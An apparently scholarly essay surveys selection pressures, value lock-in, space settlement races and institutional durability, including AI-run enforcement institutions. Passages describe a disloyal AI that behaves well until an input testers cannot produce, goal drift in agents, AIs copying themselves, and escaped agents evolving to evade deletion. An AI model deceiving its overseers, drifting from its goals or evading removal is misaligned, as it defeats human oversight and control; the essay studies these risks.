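Anyone who wants to protect biological humans has a weakness that the paperclip maker lacks. Christiano points out that such a machine could threaten to release an engineered plague, while humans could make no equivalent threat against it. Humans could freeze some people and revive them later, but most would hate to live in a world where that was necessary. Machines are also vulnerable because they rely on complicated infrastructure. If an AI system's goal is defined as whatever a certain person wants, a rival can also redirect the system by persuading that person. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all conversation, but this would badly damage the lives they were trying to protect.

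Carlsmith worries that people who take time to ask whether their strategy causes suffering may lose to others who never ask, even if those others would be appalled by the answer. People in a hurry may also take risks that more careful people would not, and the willingness to take those risks can itself be an advantage.

Suppose a cautious power and a reckless power each value their own victory at 3 and the destruction of both sides at 0. The cautious power values its rival's victory at 2, because the world would at least survive. The reckless power values its rival's victory at 0. The cautious power moves first and can surrender, attack or wait. A side that attacks has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying both. If the cautious power waits, the reckless power has the same three choices. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

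Given the chance, the reckless power will attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to it and waiting is worth 1.5. The cautious power can foresee this. Surrendering is worth 2 to the cautious power, attacking first is worth 1.8, and waiting to be attacked is worth 1.2, so it surrenders even though it has the same weapon. If both sides waited, the outcome would be worth 2.5 to the cautious power, but it cannot trust its rival to wait.

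Christiano's symmetry argument does not cover this case, because it assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a similar problem he describes, a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half. The holders of the other 99 per cent cannot copy the threat if they want the world to survive.

These disadvantages aren't unique to good values. Carlsmith acknowledges to a questioner that a rival with terrible goals might also have scruples, or fragile creatures of its own to protect. But selection may work on many rivals over a long period, and a single rival without these handicaps is enough to cause trouble.

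### Burning the cosmic commons

Robin Hanson, whose views on cultural drift concern human groups, had earlier worked out what selection might do to settlers in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who travel between "oases", such as stars. A small craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony later sends out seeds of its own, many of which dust and cosmic rays destroy on the way. The expected number that reach the next stop is

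*G* = *R*/(*C* · *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources after it has built its launching equipment, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to arrive. Staying longer at an oasis raises *R* but delays the next departure.

Hanson asks which colonists will be at the front of the expansion. Suppose each hop covers 10 light years and takes 20 years. One group stays 80 years at each oasis and launches 1,000 seeds, of which 10 arrive. Another stays only 30 years and launches 100 seeds, of which one arrives. The patient group multiplies tenfold at each stop but advances 10 light years per century. The hasty group doesn't multiply, but it advances twice as fast, so after 10,000 years it is 1,000 light years ahead.

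At the front, *G* therefore falls to 1. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, some colonists could leave sooner or fly farther without dying out, and their descendants would pull ahead. Nearly everything a colony produces then goes into seeds that never arrive. Hanson gives an extreme example in which a seed faces a constant risk per light year. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

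Hanson's colonists will wait indefinitely for an investment to pay off, provided the returns keep pace with the advancing frontier. So selection rewards patience in this model, as Christiano argues, but only patience that helps colonists stay in front. Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and therefore hurry to catch up instead of settling down.

Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. His model predicts that colonists at the front would leave large amounts of matter and starlight unused, because these could not support fast enough growth to interest them. People with other values might follow in a second wave and live on what was left. Hanson mentions slower waves but does not model them in detail. He notes that a wave travelling at less than 79 per cent of the first one's speed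 would reach less than half the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance.

Carlsmith uses this race as an example of competition that makes everyone worse off, and that an agreement could therefore end. That is right if the colonists want to use the oases eventually. But Hanson's selection effect favours colonists who value whatever keeps them ahead. After enough generations they may have become locusts who no longer want an agreement, even if diplomacy could have solved the problem at the start.

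The number of generations is therefore crucial. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, while its own model of long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to the stars there.

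Suppose a line of probes has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its founders' goals in each generation. Crossing a billion light years in hops of 100 light years takes 10 million generations, and the chance that the goals survive is about one in 22,000. Flying directly to a galaxy that far away and then spreading to its stars takes two generations, and the chance that the goals are lost is two in a million. Direct flights would make Shulman's optimism much more reasonable. However, *Space races* notes that its model did not optimise for speed, and competition might lead settlers to choose different methods.

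### Does defence beat attack in space?

Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, and ignores any difference in what it takes to defend one. If attackers could easily seize settled stars, a civilisation would have to keep competing after the expansion ended, building weapons for as long as it had dangerous neighbours. Carlsmith points out that an arms race with locusts would be especially hard to end, because they would enjoy building weapons.

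He says that people often tell him they are confident that defence will have the advantage in space, which surprises him. A commenter on his talk puts the probability of this at about 80 per cent and concludes that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter thinks that because stars are far apart and hard to reach quickly, whoever arrives first could hold one by using a small fraction of its resources on defence, while an attacker would have to send far more. The 20 per cent estimate implies that locusts would take nearly everything if attack had the advantage and almost nothing if defence did.

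The same discussion raises some strong objections. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge incoming projectiles, so their owners would have to give up significant efficiency to be safe. An attacker might also be able to make stars explode or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could cause vacuum decay. Another reader asks how this fits with a belief that defence has the advantage. The commenter answers that the advantage lies in keeping resources from people who want them, and vacuum decay would give nobody any resources. The two views are consistent, but they imply that a civilisation that could easily defend itself against conquest might still be destroyed.

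Scholars disagree just as sharply about whether settling space would lead to war at all. In a Nautilus essay, Phil Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonisation could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Thomas Hobbes thought people without a common ruler had reason to fear one another constantly. Whether that would apply to civilisations light years apart depends largely on how easily they could harm each other.

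A strong defence would also make arriving first more valuable, as in Assadi's example of stars that nobody can take from their first owner. Suppose that one group waits a million years to think about what it wants. With no rivals, it will lose very little of the reachable universe. But if a rival from the same planet leaves at once and travels at the same speed, the rival will reach every galaxy a million years earlier and can keep them all. Shulman's comparison, in which probes lost almost nothing by carrying different goals, assumed that both civilisations set out at about the same time. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk warns of this kind of race, in which people who want to reflect fall behind and protections against locusts or vacuum decay come too late.

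Locusts might also come from elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks that humanity would lose to a fully developed alien civilisation of locusts or face a wasteful arms race with it, though he guesses that life is too rare for one to be within reach. If he is right, any locusts that humanity meets will descend from its own civilisation. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) argues that the mix of personalities on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If probes travel at close to the speed of light, the most important part of that era may be before the first launch, because no later probe could catch them to enforce a rule.

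## Could a blocking institution last for millions of years?

A rule for space settlers might have to be in force before the first launch, and would then have to hold for as long as their descendants kept travelling. An institution's likely lifespan depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given period if it has survived until then. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, an institution has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, its rate must stay below about 7 in 10 million a year.

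An institution's prospects are much better if the rate keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent per century and halves every century. The chance of lasting forever is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which comes to about 81 per cent. Nearly all the danger lies in the first few centuries.

A slower decline in risk may not be enough for an institution to last forever. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the institution has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 19 per cent chance of lasting a billion, but no chance of lasting forever. This is because these risks add up without limit, though very slowly, whereas risks that start at 10 per cent and halve each century add up to only 20 per cent. A risk that stops falling is worse still. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*,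 an online discussion of extinction models, considers a risk that levels off at one in 10,000 a year. The chance of surviving another million years is then about 10⁻⁴³.

History offers little sign that an institution's risk of ending keeps falling as it ages. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood) describes a study of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. Their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, however long they had already ruled. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of collapse for premodern states rose steeply over their first two centuries or so and then levelled off. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. If the risk stays level, a lucky few states can last for thousands of years, but not for millions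 unless the risk is extremely low.

### Why past governments fell

The most detailed case that the risk could keep falling is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make lock-in possible, which they define as an event that greatly reduces the number of ways some feature of the future could turn out. Institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal, such as a ban on certain weapons, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that people are likely to do it.

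The paper begins with reasons governments have fallen. One is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreign countries can also weaken a government by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The paper also repeats the myth of the Japanese gun ban. A world government would have no foreign rivals.

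Leaders also die, and their successors may hold different views. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so ending ageing might stabilise governments less than one would expect. New technology can also favour new values, as farming favoured hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would matter less once one coalition dominated the world, because an invention would rarely help a powerless faction enough to overtake the coalition.

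Finally, many rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside. A government whose army consisted of loyal machines would not have this problem. The paper offers these points only as a reason not to treat past instability as strong evidence about the future, not as proof that a future government would be stable.

### Storing a goal without errors

A written text leaves many questions open, whether it is a constitution or a scripture. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they think of a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing goals as minds instead, either uploads or AGI systems that have studied the founders' intentions in detail. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution.

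Such a mind would be a digital file, and computers can repair errors in files. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping each year, and that a computer compares 21 copies once a year and restores the majority value. To corrupt the bit, at least 11 copies would have to flip in the same year, and the probability of that is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A file of 10¹⁵ bits would then have about a one-in-three-million chance of any error in a million years. More sophisticated error-correcting codes need much less storage. Computers can protect calculations similarly by running each step on several machines and keeping the most common answer.

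These figures assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hit the computer would destroy all 21 copies at once, so the institution would need to keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be only 37 per cent. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for several years. Machines that ran on nuclear power could keep running without sunlight, so their risk should be much lower than ours.

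### Keeping the enforcers loyal

A perfect record of a goal is useless if the AI systems that act on it pursue a different one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. They think this problem would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for companies today, because the institution could forbid anyone else to use less carefully designed systems. It could then use systems of roughly human ability and spend a long time inspecting each design.

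Loyal systems might still change as they learn. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, new experiences could shift them. Rauno Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift tested AI agents on tasks that ran to more than 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text. All the agents tended to drift further from their original goals when long tasks required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also reports that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. This drift builds up during a task without changing the underlying model, so restarting with an empty record would remove it. Drift would be harder to undo in a system that permanently changed as it learned.

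A central precaution in *AGI and Lock-in* is to return most of the institution's systems to a tested state after each short task. Systems doing research would need to go longer between resets, so each new idea or design would need approval from copies that had spent less time on the subject. For a major decision, the institution could start several copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders, let them discuss it and follow the majority. Bostrom had similarly suggested that an upload, before altering its own mind, could make a copy of itself with the authority to reverse the change.

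Majority voting protects very well against random drift. If each of nine judges independently has a 1 per cent chance of drifting before a decision, a majority will have drifted in only about one decision in 80 million. But copies of the same mind may share a weakness. If one case in 10,000 involves an argument that would persuade every copy to abandon the founders' goal, adding more judges does not reduce that risk.

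Testing has a similar gap. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may be practically impossible for the testers. The institution could closely supervise any system that received an unprecedented input. It could also examine the system's internal calculations for signs of a hidden plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that such an institution could eventually build AGI whose reasoning its inspectors could largely understand.

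If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could prevent its systems from considering it. Even incoherent values might last if nobody examined them closely. In the extreme case, the institution would halt philosophy, technology and all social change. The paper expresses particular confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. It also states that its arguments do not rule out every source of drift.

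### Watching everyone else

The institution would also have to control people and machines that did not share its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They also consider having a loyal AGI watch each person all the time, and argue that a future economy could easily afford it.

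By their figures, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. But they report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After two decades, the annual cost would be just under $20 trillion at the slower rate and about $8 billion at the faster rate.

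An AGI might not understand what a much more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to ban every AI more capable than its own. Cybersecurity is the paper's main uncertainty here, because an attack could do more damage if power is highly centralised.

MacAskill thinks a dictatorship might not need surveillance. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and a dictator could make them all support the regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. The power to choose preferences could harm a free society too. If moral progress depends on new generations forming their own views, a society that gave its children its present views might unintentionally end that progress.

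*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that a dominant institution could still end if it met an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself, or when usable resources eventually run out. The estimates it cites put first contact billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen galaxies within reach of one another, so an institution that controlled such a group would never meet an outsider. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue".

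### From ten years to forever

A government would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone would not make the leaders' power permanent. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term. The million-year mark falls in the seventeenth term, and they have about a 17 per cent chance of reaching the end of that term. Their chance of lasting forever is zero. If each term is also half as risky as the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the chance of lasting forever is again 81 per cent. To have any chance of lasting forever, the leaders must therefore reduce their yearly risk of losing power faster than their terms lengthen.

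MacAskill's broader concept of persistent path dependence covers events that could easily have gone differently and whose outcomes affect how good the future is for much of civilisation's lifespan. These effects can persist even if every institution changes. For example, if star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever receives them first may keep them indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, while a rule of finders keepers would favour whoever could launch first. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

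A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, asks what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. If they fought until some eliminated others, natural selection would resume among them. A strong defensive advantage could prevent this. But each institution could then enforce a ban only in its own territory, so a strategy that any one of them permitted would be safe from the others.

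### Rot

Robin Hanson thinks that complex governing structures decay from within, and software is one of his main examples in *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, separate parts come to depend on one another, and each further change becomes harder. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but its owners nearly always end up replacing it. Hanson sees the same pattern in legal systems, which occasionally need a drastic simplification like the one the Roman emperor Justinian ordered. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, although they do not seem to fail more often.

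Whole biospheres and competitive industries keep improving because new species and firms replace old ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson predicts that such a government would probably forbid interstellar settlement, because settlement would threaten its control over competition. He predicts that it would then probably decay slowly and take civilisation down with it.

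*Why Does Software Rot?* presents the general hypothesis that as systems adapt to their circumstances, they become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers the open-source software behind the internet, including the web server Apache, as a counterexample. This software shows that rot can be slow, but it is only a few decades old.

Resets are a partial answer to Hanson. An institution with a perfect copy of its original design could always return to it, which no empire or firm has been able to do. But that design would suit the world in which it was made. A country that restored its laws of 1800 would remove two centuries of accumulated exceptions, but it would also lose every rule about aircraft. A completely stagnant society would avoid this problem because its circumstances would hardly change. Hanson leaves open whether a very simple government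 with few connections between its parts would escape rot. If it would, a body that enforced a single ban might last much longer than one that managed the whole economy.

He also denies that immortality makes values stable. Cities, nations and clubs can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, as do people's values over a lifetime. This is a good objection to relying on immortal rulers, but a weaker one against an institution that regularly consults unaltered copies of its founders, since no city or club has ever been able to do that.

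### Evolution under a dictatorship

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises another objection in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* Permanence on an evolutionary timescale means tens of thousands of generations. Over that time, any inherited trait that helped people have more children under the regime would spread, including traits that helped them resist it. The ruling family would also change through chance, mutation and poor choices of partner.

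But genetic change is slow, so a regime that tested a sample of its subjects' genes in each generation could notice such a trait spreading long before it became common. In the same discussion, another participant suggests that the regime could engineer people to be docile, or sterilise everyone and produce children in artificial wombs. He adds that animals have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. Miller asks why rulers would go to such trouble when machines could do their subjects' work. If he is right, people would be more likely to face extinction than endless oppression.

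Miller doubts that an AI ruler would escape evolution. If its values never changed, its subjects would eventually find ways around it, just as gazelles would escape a cheetah that couldn't respond to their new tactics. If its values did change, it could keep up with its subjects, but its original values would not be permanent.

This overlooks a third possibility, which is that an AI could keep its goals fixed and change its methods in response to its subjects, just as a cheetah can learn new tactics and still hunt gazelles. It is uncertain whether goals and methods would stay separate in a mind that never stopped learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resets and supervision because they do not want to rely on that separation.

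### Families, friends and factions

An institution might also break up into factions. The philosopher Joao Fabiano and the biological anthropologist Diego Caleiro considered ways to achieve global cooperation without strong subgroups that compete aggressively, and found none of them satisfactory. They compare the formation of subgroups to water vapour condensing around tiny droplets.

Suppose a society bans favouritism towards one's own group but still allows monogamy. People favour their spouses and children, and the habit gradually spreads to larger groups. Suppose the society then alters everyone's brain to make them equally willing to cooperate with anybody. Some pairs will still happen to work together more often, learn each other's ways and find it more efficient to continue. If the society bans lasting partnerships, groups will form around people who are good at making decisions. To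 stop that, it would have to eliminate differences in leadership ability, and by then hardly any individuality would be left. Fabiano and Caleiro regard this as too close to the kind of disaster cooperation was supposed to prevent.

They also think a peaceful society may lose the will to defend itself. Groups that are generous to their members and hostile to outsiders tend to beat groups that are generous to everyone. A tolerant society could survive by punishing favouritism, but the more peaceful it became, the more its members would object to punishing anyone.

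Their standard is much stricter than a ban on one strategy requires. Friends and families can form as long as none gains the power to break the ban. Frequent resets would also disrupt alliances among AI enforcers, because a system that forgets past favours has little reason to return them. Long-serving supervisors would be a greater risk, since they would need to remember more.

Fabiano and Caleiro also warn that whatever threatens one part of a uniform society threatens all of it. Suppose a civilisation has 100 provinces, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given century. If they are identical and always fail together, the whole civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, that chance is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. Diversity therefore protects a civilisation from extinction but may weaken its bans, because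 a strategy that can spread could start from a single province where enforcement has collapsed.

### Laws across light years

Distance makes supervision and punishment slow. If a colony 1,000 light years away broke the law, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. In those 2,000 years, a population that doubled every 20 years would have time for 100 doublings, far more than it would need to use up everything nearby. The means of enforcement must therefore travel with the colonists.

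Bostrom proposes building colonists with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require them to ensure that their offspring shared this desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone settlement until it had developed the technology to control its colonies.

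The risk per colony would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose. Suppose the first colony has a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting and the number of new colonies doubles each generation. If the risk per colony only halves each generation, the expected number of defections stays at 1/1,000 per generation. If the risk falls to a quarter each generation, the expected total over all generations is only 1/500.

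Colonies must also remain loyal after their founding. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If every star had a colony, and each colony had a one-in-a-trillion chance of defecting per century, one would defect about every 1,000 years. Loyal neighbours might suppress it, but the defensive advantage that could keep a settled galaxy peaceful would also make a rebellious colony very hard to retake. The colony would have equal difficulty conquering its neighbours.

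Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a civilisation that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years. If it spread farther, each expedition could carry a complete copy of its values. Distant branches might develop different habits, but they could carry an agreed procedure for settling their differences if they met again.

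### Strategies nobody foresaw

Error correction ensures that a machine stores and follows its instructions accurately, but it does not ensure that the instructions suit a new situation. Suppose that founders who feared runaway copying allow each upload to make only one copy a year. An upload that runs a thousand times faster, or grows into a single enormous mind, could take over the economy without breaking this law, and perfect error correction would preserve the loophole.

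A stored mind could close some loopholes, because a judge who knew why the founders made the law could extend it to a new case. But the founders may not have had a view that settles the case. If uploads constantly exchanged parts of their minds, it might be unclear what counted as a copy. *AGI and Lock-in* describes such changes in the meaning of basic concepts as especially difficult to handle. The judge must also hear about the new strategy in time, which may be difficult while the strategy is still rare.

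Whether the institution could last forever depends on how many dangerous strategies are left to discover. Suppose there are 1,000, and the institution has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing each one. Its chance of containing them all is about 37 per cent, whether the discoveries take a century or a billion years. If its chance of containing each one rises to 99.99 per cent, its chance of containing them all rises to about 90 per cent. If there is no end to the dangerous strategies, an institution with any constant failure rate above zero will eventually fail to contain one.

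MacAskill expects new technologies to run out at what he calls technological maturity, when a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. But strategies also include new ideas and new ways of organising people or machines, which may take much longer to run out. An institution could forbid research to keep the remaining strategies undiscovered, but it would then have no experience of dealing with them if the ban ever lapsed.

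## Can a society change which strategies win instead of banning them?

A dangerous strategy may do little harm, even after people discover it, if it gives its users no advantage. Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from fitter rivals. A society can stop the rivals from arising, or it can change what competition rewards. He gives prevention only a supporting role, so his approach depends mainly on changing the rewards through taxes, subsidies and property law.

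### Taxing the faster type

Bostrom would penalise agents that lack consciousness or leisure only when they reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. A singleton could also restrict what non-eudaemonic agents may own, limiting their ability to pay for more copies of themselves. He would ban only the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans.

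Bostrom doubts that voluntary spending would be enough to protect a life people value without a tax, although governments don't have to tax investment to make people spend money on holidays. Rivals may seize property, and people's values may change. Even perfectly secure property rights would protect only what eudaemonic agents already own, leaving the unclaimed resources of space to whoever takes them first. Each person also has too little influence to make contributing worthwhile.

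Suppose a million people would each gain $1,000 if eudaemonic agents survived, and a fund could guarantee this if each person gave $100. If one person's $100 raises the chance of success by one in a million, that increase is worth a tenth of a cent to the giver. So nobody gives, although a compulsory $100 tax would leave each person $900 better off.

The tax on the competitive type must roughly match its advantage. If eudaemonic agents grow at 3 per cent a year and their competitors at 5 per cent, a tax that takes 2 percentage points from the competitors' growth keeps the shares constant. No government could estimate the gap exactly, and even a small error in a fixed tax would eventually reduce one type to almost nothing. A tax that rises with the competitors' share solves this problem. If the tax is 4 percentage points multiplied by their share, it equals their 2-point advantage when they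 hold half of the total. Their share falls when it is above half and rises when it is below, so it settles at half.

Paying the revenue to eudaemonic agents reduces the tax required to protect them, especially when they hold a small share of wealth. If competitors hold 90 per cent of wealth, a tax of 0.2 points on them funds a subsidy of 1.8 points for eudaemonic agents, and both types grow at 4.8 per cent. If competitors hold only 10 per cent, they must pay 1.8 points, and both types grow at 3.2 per cent.

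### Small leaks

Suppose that competitors who avoid the flat tax of 2 points start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows at 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 3 per cent. Their share reaches about 7 per cent after a century and half of the total after about 230 years. The avoiders eventually own most of the wealth even though the tax works perfectly on everyone who pays it.

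Enforcement can be imperfect if the authorities find evaders quickly enough. The untaxed share of wealth levels off at half if they bring 1 per cent of untaxed wealth into the tax system each year, and shrinks towards zero if they bring in more than 2 per cent. A lower tax also helps, because evaders gain less from avoiding it. With the tax of 0.2 points, an untaxed share of 1 per cent would take about 2,300 years to grow to half. But the authorities cannot collect from evaders in a country beyond their reach, which is one reason Bostrom wants a singleton.

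### Breeding or natural selection?

AI companies and their customers already choose which AI systems to keep, copy and replace. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that these choices would not prevent harmful traits from evolving. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain his argument and reply to it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness, and Hendrycks doubts that the special circumstances that favour altruism, such as kinship, will apply to advanced AI. He expects companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and expects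 those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet those conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders rarely let aggressive animals reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so they compare AI to a domesticated species. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, they add, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

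Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand less about how it works. The comparison is also weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A firm that uses an AI agent to win contracts may not mind if the agent deceives other people.

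Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. But they doubt that breeders can keep control of AI, because developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems escape, whereas farmers selected animals for traits that did not, such as the taste of their milk. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to write code and use other computers.

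Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 100,000 test tasks have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but a billion tasks after release would produce about 1,000 such failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dangerous AI system can be copied far faster than a dangerous dog can breed.

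The two sides disagree most about how close AI is to escaping human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Natural selection also requires inherited differences among the copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models can reproduce with such differences, and that selection makes them better at reproducing. But the only real large language model tested, one of the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. The paper concludes that large, capable models are not on course to evolve this way, though they might deliberately modify themselves and pass on the changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that people will decide, at least initially, which systems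 receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

If AI agents started multiplying in the wild, attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a billion escaped agents multiply fivefold each week and defenders then delete 90 per cent of them, so their numbers halve each week. One in a million carries a change that lets it avoid half of the deletions, so its descendants multiply 2.75-fold each week. After eight weeks, the total has fallen by more than 99 per cent, but nearly half of the survivors carry the change and the total is about to rise. A tax can likewise favour agents that are good at avoiding it.

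Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry thinks that escaped agents would lead to a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so he, Müller and colleagues, and Bostrom would all ban the most dangerous type.

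Such a ban needs a clear definition of what it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances, pass on changes, produce variations, face selection and act on the outside world. They would also require developers to record each agent's lineage and be able to revoke any variant.

### Selection experiments on AI agents

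In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how prices alone can change a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model but had different written instructions. They received one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid no fines but lost 1 unit for every token they wrote. Bankrupt agents left the market, and new agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced them. The agents received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not plan to exploit the payment rules.

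With fines for errors, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. With a charge for tokens, average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem. Accuracy, which had no effect on an agent's income, also fell, from 37 to 10 per cent. The model tends to get more sums right when it writes out its working, but selection favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In a comparison group where agents left at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, though this change was not statistically significant. Random changes in the instructions therefore do not explain the fall in accuracy under the token charge.

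This was breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because the experimenters set the rules for all copying, yet it produced agents that would be useless to most customers. It did not produce a drive to survive or dominate, and real customers would stop paying for wrong answers wherever they could check them. Still, the result suggests that using taxes to influence AI could change traits that nobody meant to change. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI tokens to reduce the economic risks of AI, and that tax could have such side effects.

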